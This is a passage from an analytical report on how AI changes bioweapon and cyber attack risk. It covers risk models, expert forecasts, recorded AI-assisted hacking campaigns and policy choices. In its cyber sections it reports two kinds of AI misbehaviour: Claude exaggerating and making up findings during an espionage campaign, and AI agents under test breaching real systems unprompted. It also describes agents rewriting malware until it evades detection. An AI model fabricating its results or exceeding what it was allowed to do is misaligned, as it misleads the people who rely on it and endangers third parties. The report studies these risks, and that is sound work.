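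The figure of 2,000 deaths is the median of the simulations, which is why it is lower than 0.15% of 2.5 million, or 3,750. In a few simulations, several quantities are high at once, and these pull the mean well above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the mean is about four times the median both with and without AI help. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would normally want the mean, so the headline figures may understate what prevention is worth.

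The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it appears. They had read his reasoning in a draft, and he advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts, so his figures may have anchored theirs. Some reviewers' intervals did not overlap. The six specialists also expected AI to add fewer people; their median count rose from 75,000 to 350,000.

If AI also passed the virus discovery threshold, the model's estimates would rise to a 1.3% annual chance of an epidemic and about 52,000 deaths a year. The number of capable people would not change, because the potential harm would increase without lowering the minimum skill needed. Most of the extra deaths come from Righetti's assumption that such an epidemic would kill 10 million people on average instead of 2.5 million.

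### Why risk rises less than the head count

The number of capable people rises elevenfold in the model, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because the added people are on average less likely to try. In the baseline, biologists with doctorates are a fifth of the capable people but account for about three quarters of the expected attempts. Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates and thirty times as likely as everyone else. AI help adds about 20,000 of these biologists and about a million other people, so the average attempt rate among capable people falls from 0.079 to 0.050 per million per year.

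It would have fallen further if he had not also assumed that graduates and everyone else would try twice as often once AI had improved their chances. Without this assumption, the simple multiplication gives an annual risk with AI help of 0.68% instead of 1.13%. Nearly half the increase in risk therefore comes from a guess about motives, which no test of an AI model could check.

The annual risk with AI help would rise much more, to nearly 7%, if the new people all tried as often as the biologists. Even that could be too low if, as Amodei suspects, skill and malice are negatively correlated. Righetti instead assumes that biologists are more likely to try, because they are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success. He mentions Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom investigators suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. But a capable AI system could remove these differences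 in awareness and expectations by telling novices that the project is feasible. The gap in attempt rates may therefore shrink just when AI adds the most people, and assuming that the novices' rate only doubles could be too low.

### How poorly anyone knows the attempt rate

The attempt rate is the main source of uncertainty in Righetti's estimate of how likely an epidemic is. He counts someone as making an attempt if they spend at least a month on the project. His 90% interval for the attempt rate spans a factor of 100 for both biologists and STEM graduates. His interval for the number of biologists spans only a factor of ten, and his interval for the chance that an attack causes an epidemic spans only a factor of four. Deaths per epidemic are as uncertain as the attempt rate, but they do not affect how likely an epidemic is.

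The effects of attempt rate and skill multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

He derives the attempt rate from comparisons with other kinds of violence, none of which is a close match. One database lists 13 people who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and about half of them apparently had a degree. That is about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates per year, assuming some 20 million graduates. This estimate could be too high because most of the 13 may never have wanted to cause an epidemic, but the database probably also misses many plots, which would make it too low.

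Another comparison is with plots to assassinate American presidents. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, which matches 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults. The main text's figure therefore seems to be about thirty times too high.

The same appendix gives an overall rate of one attempt per billion people per year, with an interval of 0.2 to 20 per billion. The model uses 30 per billion for STEM graduates, which is above that interval. If graduates and everyone else tried at the appendix's rate, doubling with AI help as before, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from about 0.12% to 0.28%. Nearly all of that chance would still come from biologists, so making a million novices capable would add little to it.

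Applied to all 220 million people, not only the capable ones, the model's rates also imply that between two and three people a year already spend a month or more trying to make an epidemic virus, almost all without success. Righetti does not draw out this implication. The implied rate is several times the rate in the database, which lists 13 people in three decades for any biological agent. Either most attempts go unrecorded or the model's rates for novices are too high.

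Some attempts may go unrecorded. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually have such intentions. Security agencies may have better information, but outside researchers cannot check it.

### Whether easier means create more attempts

If people try harmful things partly because they expect to succeed, AI will raise the attempt rate as well as the number of capable people. A project that takes a year and has a 1% chance of success is much less tempting than one that takes three months and has a 20% chance. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs by post, and Aum Shinrikyo might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been as accessible then as it is now. Publicity could also raise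 the attempt rate, since there is some evidence that reporting of mass shootings inspires imitators.

Terrorists usually choose simple methods such as bombs and guns, and AI does not make these any less available. Many want attention for a cause or have supporters they do not want to infect. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much harm a virus can do, yet it does not appear to have increased either group's interest in biological weapons.

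These groups are poor guides to how a lone attacker would behave, since a lone attacker has fewer allies to protect and may want the attention that an unprecedented attack would bring. The evidence from COVID-19 counts against the idea that awareness alone produces attempts, but the pandemic made viruses more prominent without making them easier to produce, so it did not test what happens when the expected chance of success rises. Righetti's assumed doubling is a reasonable middle value, though the evidence is also consistent with no change or a tenfold increase.

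Attempts also come in waves. The number of jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. An average over a quiet period will understate the rate during a wave, and an average over a wave will overstate the long-run rate.

### Asking experts to convert test scores into risk

Righetti's method needs an uplift trial, which takes months. Benchmarks are much quicker to run, so Murray and colleagues tried to connect them directly to risk. In a pilot published in March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they showed experts tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The experts estimated how a model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty would change the probabilities in a cyber attack scenario.

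Their later cyber risk model applies this approach to nine kinds of attack. It splits each attack into steps and uses scores on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, to estimate each factor in the risk. Human experts and language models acting as experts made the estimates. The risk model then combines these estimates in simulations to compare the risk with and without AI.

This lets an analyst update the estimate on the day a new model comes out. But the expert has to judge several things at once, including whether solving a challenge means a model can do the corresponding step against a real target, whether criminals would use the model well, and how many more would start. A trial with human participants replaces at least part of that judgement with a measurement. Simulated experts make the process cheaper, but language models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes,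 so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The method also stops working once models solve every task in the benchmark, because a better model cannot get a higher score.

### Panels of forecasters and their record

Researchers can also ask a panel for the probability of the outcome directly. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The fivefold increase is similar to the sixfold increase among Righetti's reviewers, but the two results are not independent, because Righetti worked on the survey and used it to set his parameters.

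The experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but it had already done so by the time Williams and colleagues published the survey in 2025. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk had already risen to 1.5% a year. But the experts may have imagined that a model able to pass the test could also do much of a virologist's other work. If they had known how soon a model would pass, some might have considered the test a weaker sign of danger.

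Far fewer novices completed the work in the wet-laboratory trial than forecasters had expected, with or without AI. Experts therefore overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory, whereas they underestimated how quickly models would improve on written tests. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest treating forecasts about tests and forecasts about people separately. Neither shows how well experts estimate the chance of an attack, because attacks are so rare that a panel's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades without anyone being able to tell.

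In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a broader panel of 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025, and could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses within five years. Without further measures against AI risks, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI-enabled weapons and cyber attacks, the average was above 10% even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions.

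Righetti's AI scenario implies about a 5% chance of an epidemic in five years, and most such epidemics would be large. The panel's figure is compatible with this estimate because it covers many more actors and weapons, and because a cyber attack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. But the panel's answers are hard to accept together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the total would be lower, but probably still substantial. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures are more useful for ranking risks than for estimating any one of them.

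### Many people over many years

A small annual chance adds up. Suppose each of N capable people independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and over T years it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵀ. With a million capable people and a p of one in 100 million, which is close to the average in Righetti's AI scenario, the chance is 1% in one year, 39% in 50 years and 63% in a century. If N rises to 100 million and p stays the same, it is 63% in a single year.

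The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds a general argument on this reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but among billions of people there would be enough who did to make it happen. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

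John Sotos, a physician, put numbers on the argument in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, also published in 2019. His model has two main parameters: the number of people or groups able to end civilisation (N) and the yearly chance that each of them does so (p). A civilisation's expected lifetime is then at most about 1 ÷ (N × p) years, and half of such civilisations would have ended by about 0.69 ÷ (N × p) years. If N is a million and p is one in 100 million, the expected lifetime is at most about 100 years, and half would have ended by about 69 years. Sotos used publications in a medical database to estimate how many people might acquire the skills, and concluded that humanity's median survival time could be decades to centuries. He also offered short lifetimes like these as a reason why astronomers have found no other civilisations.

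Sotos's calculation is about people who can end civilisation, whereas Righetti's attackers need only cause 10,000 deaths. Publishing a biology paper is very weak evidence that someone could do either. Sotos's calculation is best read as conditional. If a technology ever lets a million individuals end civilisation, even an extremely low p is too high.

N and p are not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. In Righetti's model, the average p falls from about 1.6 to 1.0 per 100 million as AI adds people who are less likely to try. Multiplying the larger N by the old p would give an annual risk of 1.8% instead of 1.1%. Using the old p could also underestimate the risk if the newcomers are more malicious, or if one attack inspires others.

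An analyst who puts a single best guess for p into the formula will overstate the long-run risk, even if the guess is right on average. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 47%, not the 63% that a constant 1% risk would give, because in half of the cases the annual risk is only 0.1% throughout. Each decade without a catastrophe would also make the lower figure more likely.

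The most damaging objection to long forecasts is that defences change, so a larger N makes disaster inevitable only if defences never catch up. If the annual risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% each year, because vaccines arrive faster or suppliers check orders more carefully, the total risk over all future time is only about 18%. If the annual risk instead falls to 0.1% and stays there, catastrophe is again nearly certain, but over thousands of years rather than a century or two. Bostrom allows for changing defences, since his hypothesis applies only to a world with little ability to stop individuals in advance or to coordinate between states.

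## Checking the estimate against recorded attacks

Cyber attacks happen every day, unlike attempts to start an epidemic, so analysts can compare what they expect AI to do with what attackers have done. Different accounts of AI's effect predict different kinds of attack.

If AI mainly makes new people capable, so that N rises, some attacks should come from people whose own skill falls well short of what the attack required. If it mainly helps people who were already capable, so that k rises, known groups should attack more targets in less time. If barriers other than skill still stop most attacks, attempts should increase but serious successes should not. These effects can occur together, since a tool that lets a state group attack thirty organisations at once may also let a student attack one.

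### Known groups working faster

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was the first large cyber attack in which AI did most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to look for weaknesses, break in, collect passwords and sort the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

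GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group, already had money, professional organisation and the ability to build a system that coordinated many copies of Claude, though its hacking tools were mostly open-source. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. These are all Anthropic's judgements, and it could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups might now be able to run such a campaign. This case cannot show that, because GTG-1002 was almost certainly capable before it used Claude.

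Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which involved established groups. One was a Russian espionage operation that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard. The operators had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Such a group used to have to spend time and money on new tools once its malware could be detected, and this automation may save it much of both. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective already known for large data thefts, also used Claude. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

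Microsoft has reported similar speed from state groups that use ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, the China-aligned group Storm-0940, active since 2021, used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations from September 2026. The group made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but an ordinary script can guess passwords that fast. Several times, the group also went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which is better evidence that AI contributed.

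Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that by late November, Microsoft had named five more Chinese and North Korean groups that use ARTEX. One of them, Salt Typhoon, has existed for almost a decade, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, so these groups probably gained mostly speed and scale.

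### Attackers with less skill than their attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal "with only basic coding skills" who sold ransomware that AI had written. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Ransomware sellers leave the break-ins to their buyers, so the case shows only that AI enabled a person with little skill to do one step of an attack. How many complete attacks AI added depends on what the buyers could already do.

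A French-speaking activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 went much further alone. In the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. The attacker also took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions. The attacker used this and other stolen data to build a site on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

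It is unclear how unskilled this attacker was to begin with, though Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers. The attacker also had a custom scanner that found other people's exposed AI keys and switched between them. The stolen keys gave the attacker a month of AI use and hid the attacker's traffic among that of the keys' owners. Somebody who could build such a scanner unaided was not a novice. If Claude wrote most of it, Anthropic's description may be right, but the finished tool would look much the same whoever wrote it.

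Two members of another group, GTG-10007, were undergraduates in a Chinese university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. With AI agents working around the clock, the group found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Because the students had relevant training, they are poor evidence that AI makes novices capable. They are more like the technician in the earlier five-step example, who was already close to being able to do the task.

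In October 2026, the security researcher Snorre Fagerland watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that the hacker gave instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters to AI agents running on Cairn, an open-source platform. The agents, which appeared to use DeepSeek and Claude Code, did almost everything else. Fagerland estimates that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, which is within the $10,000 budget of a single attacker in RAND's OC2 category. But a successful break-in typically took 23 hours, so 100 of them add up to about 2,300 hours of work. The agents did this in roughly three weeks, which is too little time for one person to do that much work even without sleeping.

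Nobody has established how skilled this hacker was. The instructions outlined some preferred tactics, which suggests at least a little knowledge. The campaign is an example of a higher k if the hacker was an experienced criminal, or of AI adding one to N if the hacker was a beginner. The agents needed so little direction that a beginner could probably have run much the same campaign. Sperisen and colleagues inferred the same from their tests, but neither they nor Fagerland identified a beginner who had done it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, goes further, saying that ARTEX has let "low-resourced criminals" carry out complex attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But a criminal with few resources may still be skilled.

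In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger sample with similar problems, the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score that combined the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. In the second half, more low- and mid-skill users asked for help with live operations as well as with preparation. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score.

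The correlation between skill and risk may be weak partly because of how accounts entered the sample, which makes it less certain that dangerous attackers no longer need much skill. If Anthropic notices accounts either because the user is skilled or because the requests are alarming, the sample will leave out unskilled people with unremarkable requests, and the correlation will look weaker than it is. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. Their score measures how concerning an account's activity is, not whether an attack succeeded.

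### Attempts and successes

The published figures allow a rough comparison of how many targets each campaign had and how many it breached.

| Campaign | Attacker | Targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | State-sponsored group | About 30 organisations | A handful |
| GTG-50029, 2026 | One activist | 42 organisations | At least 14 |
| Cairn campaign, 2026 | One hacker | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 companies |
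| Storm-0940, 2026 | State-aligned group | Over 2,250 cloud customers | "Many", with no figure |

In all three campaigns for which there are figures, the attackers failed to break into most of their targets. But the Cairn campaign cost only about $4 per site targeted, so even with a success rate of one in twelve, each break-in cost about $50.

Many of these break-ins may have done little harm. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack affected a separate site that held only product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Other thefts were clearly serious. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The security company Gambit documented another spree in which AI agents breached 25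 companies and took at least 600,000 card records.

Other barriers therefore do not reliably stop ordinary data theft, where any weak victim will do. They may still stop attacks that would cut off essential services or kill people. None of these campaigns did either, but their operators mostly wanted data or money, so few of them may have tried.

### "Black October"

So many serious software flaws and break-ins became public in October 2026 that some security specialists called it "Black October". The disclosure of two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, caused the most alarm. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that two groups found them with the help of AI. The firm Calif used OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz used its own. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but researchers had never made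 one work.

AI's role in the month's other disclosures is less certain. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that eMudhra, an Indian company that had issued dangerously weak encryption keys, said AI had "possibly" found them. It also says AI probably helped uncover severe flaws in GitLab, a platform for software developers, and in Oracle's Java programming language.

Details of the PHP flaws leaked before a fix was ready, and several European governments took websites offline as a precaution. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. That count is a poor measure of how many people were trying, because one automated scanner can make millions of attempts.

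There was much less evidence of successful attacks, at least in the first days. In Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, published on 23 October, the security firm Hunt.io said the criminals it tracked had apparently not built a working tool by the previous afternoon. Cloudflare's chief executive had seen only anecdotal evidence of compromises. So the best-established harm from the PHP flaws that week was the disruption from owners disconnecting their own sites. More serious harm could have come later or gone unnoticed.

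The research firm VulnCheck found that the number of software flaws discovered had doubled in a year, partly because of AI. Defenders found many of these flaws, so the number of capable attackers did not necessarily double. A disclosure can still raise N for a while, because people who could never have found a flaw may be able to exploit it once the details are public. Reuters reports that AI models can write an exploit in hours, a task that used to take an experienced professional weeks or months. N falls again as owners install the fix. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, is less worried because he thinks the flaws that AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit.

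"Black October" also groups events that have little in common. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* includes an attack on a backup program's update servers that took place between April and July. Another attack, in October, hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. There was much speculation that the attackers had used AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no public confirmation.

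### Lambert's reassessment

Before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert had responded to warnings such as Rob Wiblin's, in April, that Claude Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released the model's weights that month. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its weights became public he saw little sign that much had changed. He expected more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

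On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by this argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a new era of instability without exaggerating it. News had just broken of a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but Lambert was reluctant to treat it as a sign of new harm because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of hacks.

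His original test was reasonable, but he applied it early. Attackers need time to learn to use a new model, and victims may take months to notice a break-in. The attack on the backup program's servers began in April, and people were still discussing it as news in October. The campaigns by ARTEX and Cairn users suggest more than a little has changed since his first post. But the record up to November fits the acceleration he predicted better than the collapse he thought others were predicting.

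### Biological and conventional weapons

Much less evidence is public for biology. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own products for biological weapons, so its five cases from 2026 cannot be compared with an earlier series. None of them is a confirmed plot. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Some were planning research that could make a virus more dangerous, but such research can also help people develop vaccines or recognise a natural threat early.

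These scientists already had expertise, and some apparently had specialised laboratories. One spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting a virus to mammals. The company's safeguards limited this researcher to its weakest models, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help with a project still in its very early phases. Another user, without this restriction, had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Neither case shows that AI enabled anyone to produce a weapon. If the work is dangerous, the danger comes from trained people working faster with AI's help, which the wet-laboratory trial of novices did not measure.

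A conventional weapons case shows that an obstacle can remain even when AI does much of the software work. According to Anthropic, a group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. The group already had the hardware and relevant expertise. It test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours the group was using Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the group, but this may not have ended the project, because the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

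### What the record leaves out

Many of these cases come from Anthropic, which sees only what people do with Claude and publishes the cases it finds most notable. Their number can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. Attackers can also use several companies' models, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no developer can watch them. Open-weight models catch up with the leading models within months, so developers may miss more attacks.

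Outside researchers find some of these attacks by luck. Fagerland could watch about two dozen malicious uses of Cairn only because their operators had accidentally left them exposed to the internet. Attackers found this way were careless, so a count based on them could make attackers in general look less skilled than they are. Many who report attacks also sell security products or AI models for defence, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. The evidence on the Cairn campaign is better in this respect, because Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's records and several companies confirmed an incident.

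Investigators have often judged attackers' skill by the quality of their attacks. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. If that is right, a sophisticated attack is only weak evidence that the attacker was skilled, and it isn't evidence that the attacker was unskilled. To find out whether AI is creating new capable actors, investigators need to know what the attackers could do before using AI, for instance from their education and earlier work, as with the two students. Intent can be equally hard to infer, because attacks don't always start with the operator's intent. In 2026, AI agents being tested breached real systems without anyone telling them to.

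The record includes only attacks that someone noticed. Espionage is more likely to be missing than extortion, because spies want to stay hidden while extortionists have to contact their victims. The record therefore probably understates what the most skilled spies do with AI.

Several years without a catastrophe would also provide very little evidence about the risk of rare ones. Righetti's model implies a 99.7% chance of two years without an epidemic if AI does not help attackers, and a 97.9% chance if it does, so two such years should barely change anyone's view of which case is closer to the truth. Near misses might not give much warning either, because the model implies only about one attempt by a capable person every 18 years, even with AI help. Attempts by people who are not capable should be much more common, so a rise in those would be an earlier sign of danger, if anyone detected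 and recorded them.

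## Choosing between limiting access and preparing defences

A government that accepts these estimates can try to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more people, or it can make attacks harder to complete and less damaging. In Righetti's model of biological risk, each year in which AI help is widely available and defences stay the same adds about 0.9 percentage points to the risk of an epidemic.

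Suppose the help becomes widely available in 6 months, and defences that would cancel the extra risk take 36 months to build. The exposure then lasts 30 months and adds about 2.25 percentage points to the risk. Delaying wide availability by a year cuts this to 1.35 points, and so does finishing the defences a year sooner. But if officials respond to the delay by starting work on defences a year later, the exposure still lasts 30 months and only starts later.

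### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Training the best model costs more each year, so a policy aimed at the frontier only has to cover a few large developers. But training a model with a fixed capability costs less each year (the access effect), so a policy aimed at that capability has to cover more and more people.

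If the cost of training an equally capable model falls threefold a year, a rule that now covers every developer able to spend $100 million on training must in two years cover everyone able to spend $11 million, and in four years everyone able to spend $1.2 million. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) says such rules might one day have to reach individual citizens, which it calls "both impractical and undesirable". Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

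A measure that works against one target can therefore fail against the other. For example, export controls may limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they will not stop somebody from putting eight in a basement.

Toner's argument is more convincing over ten years than over two. The most capable open-weight models still come from a handful of companies, and training a model as large as Kimi K3 costs far more than a small developer can afford. For the next few years, a government that wanted to limit access to a given level of capability would mainly have to persuade those companies. The intrusive controls she fears would come later, when small developers could train such models. But several of the companies are Chinese, so even a delay of a year or two might depend on China's agreement.

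### The adaptation buffer

Toner defines the adaptation buffer as the period that starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when models with that capability are widely available. The danger is often unclear until a frontier model has the capability, but a good forecast could start the buffer earlier.

Delaying access to dangerous capabilities gives defenders more time to prepare, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a time and postponing open releases of equally capable ones. Better forecasts, including uplift trials, also give defenders more time by letting them start earlier. Forecasting gets less attention, although starting a month earlier is worth as much to defenders as delaying access by a month.

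A December 2026 result illustrates how much time defenders can lose at the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened without planting a route to the goal. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended, so the result does not show that the models could take over a well-run company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

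OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to match it, they will do so between early January and early April 2027. An organisation that first learned of the capability in December would have one to four months left to prepare.

### Keeping the capability scarce

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) want to keep catastrophic capabilities away from malicious actors indefinitely. According to Toner, they would do this by tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft, and building safeguards into the models. Their case is strongest where one successful attack could kill millions of people and no defence is in sight. By Bostrom's and Sotos's reasoning, a government that doubts defences will ever catch up has good reason to keep N low for as long as it can.

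*Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) makes a more specific case for limits in biology. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, wrote it after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic training to make and use biological weapons. He expected other developers to catch up within months, some with weaker safeguards, because careful testing is voluntary and a company that delays a release may lose ground to competitors. He proposed compulsory testing, perhaps with a minimum testing period before release, and an agreement between the United States and China like earlier bans on chemical weapons.

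Adler concedes that laboratory materials may be more of an obstacle than he thinks. A bigger difficulty is that an agreement between two countries works only while nobody else can afford to train the model. It could gain several valuable years, but making it last "indefinitely" would require more and more countries to join and accept increasingly close inspection.

Toner would rather have a short delay and use it to prepare defences. For cyber attacks, her suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the abilities of the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she mentions order screening, vaccines that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She admits that all this could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if someone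 found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Toner also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want only a delay of a year or two. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long a delay should last. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that the delay depend on evidence, with developers releasing a model's weights only once they have shown that they can manage the risks. Compared with a fixed delay, this is stricter for the most dangerous models and looser for the rest. The reason for caution is that releasing weights is irreversible.

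### Planning for wide availability

Others think even a year is optimistic. American developers already hide their models' detailed reasoning to make distillation harder, and Anthropic does not serve customers in China, yet the gap between open and closed models has not grown. Once one company shows that something is possible, others know it is worth pursuing. Programmers can also improve the software around existing open models, so attackers could do more with them even if new ones were banned. American companies' better models make attacks using open-weight models harder only if somebody uses the better models to fix the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

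Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to organise the alternative. They describe a chain that starts with the development of a capability and its spread, and continues through harmful use and the initial harm to the wider impact. Limits on access act on development and spread. Adaptation takes both as given and acts later, as Bernardi and colleagues illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages:

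| Kind of measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use less likely | Make the names and contact details of staff harder to find |
| Defence | Makes an attempt less likely to succeed | Train staff, and let very few people open the most sensitive files |
| Remedy | Reduces the damage after a success | Keep some false documents on the server, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief sells |

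Of the four quantities in expected harm, avoidance mostly lowers the attempt rate, while defence and remedy lower the average harm per attempt. Defence can also reduce N, because some actors who could successfully attack a careless target would fail against a careful one. Another advantage of adaptation is that scientists and programmers can keep using a useful model. Its weakness is that some harms are hard to remedy. A company can restore its files from a backup, but there is no comparable remedy for the victims of an epidemic.

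### Controls on physical inputs

In biology, another option is to control the DNA, equipment and materials that an attacker needs. For instance, suppliers of synthetic DNA can check who is ordering and what the sequence is. These controls work the same way whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

Controls on materials become more valuable as AI improves. In the earlier five-step example, a novice had a 0.45% chance of completing the task without AI and a 4.05% chance with it. If screening halved the chance of obtaining materials, both figures would halve, to about 0.2% and 2%. The same control would therefore prevent nine times as many successes once AI had made the informational steps easier. Laboratory work also takes weeks or months, which gives the authorities time to act on a suspicious order, whereas an AI agent can finish a cyber attack in hours.

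Physical controls do little against a state that can make its own materials, and they work poorly if only some suppliers take part. They also have no good equivalent for cyber attacks, which require little more than rented computers.

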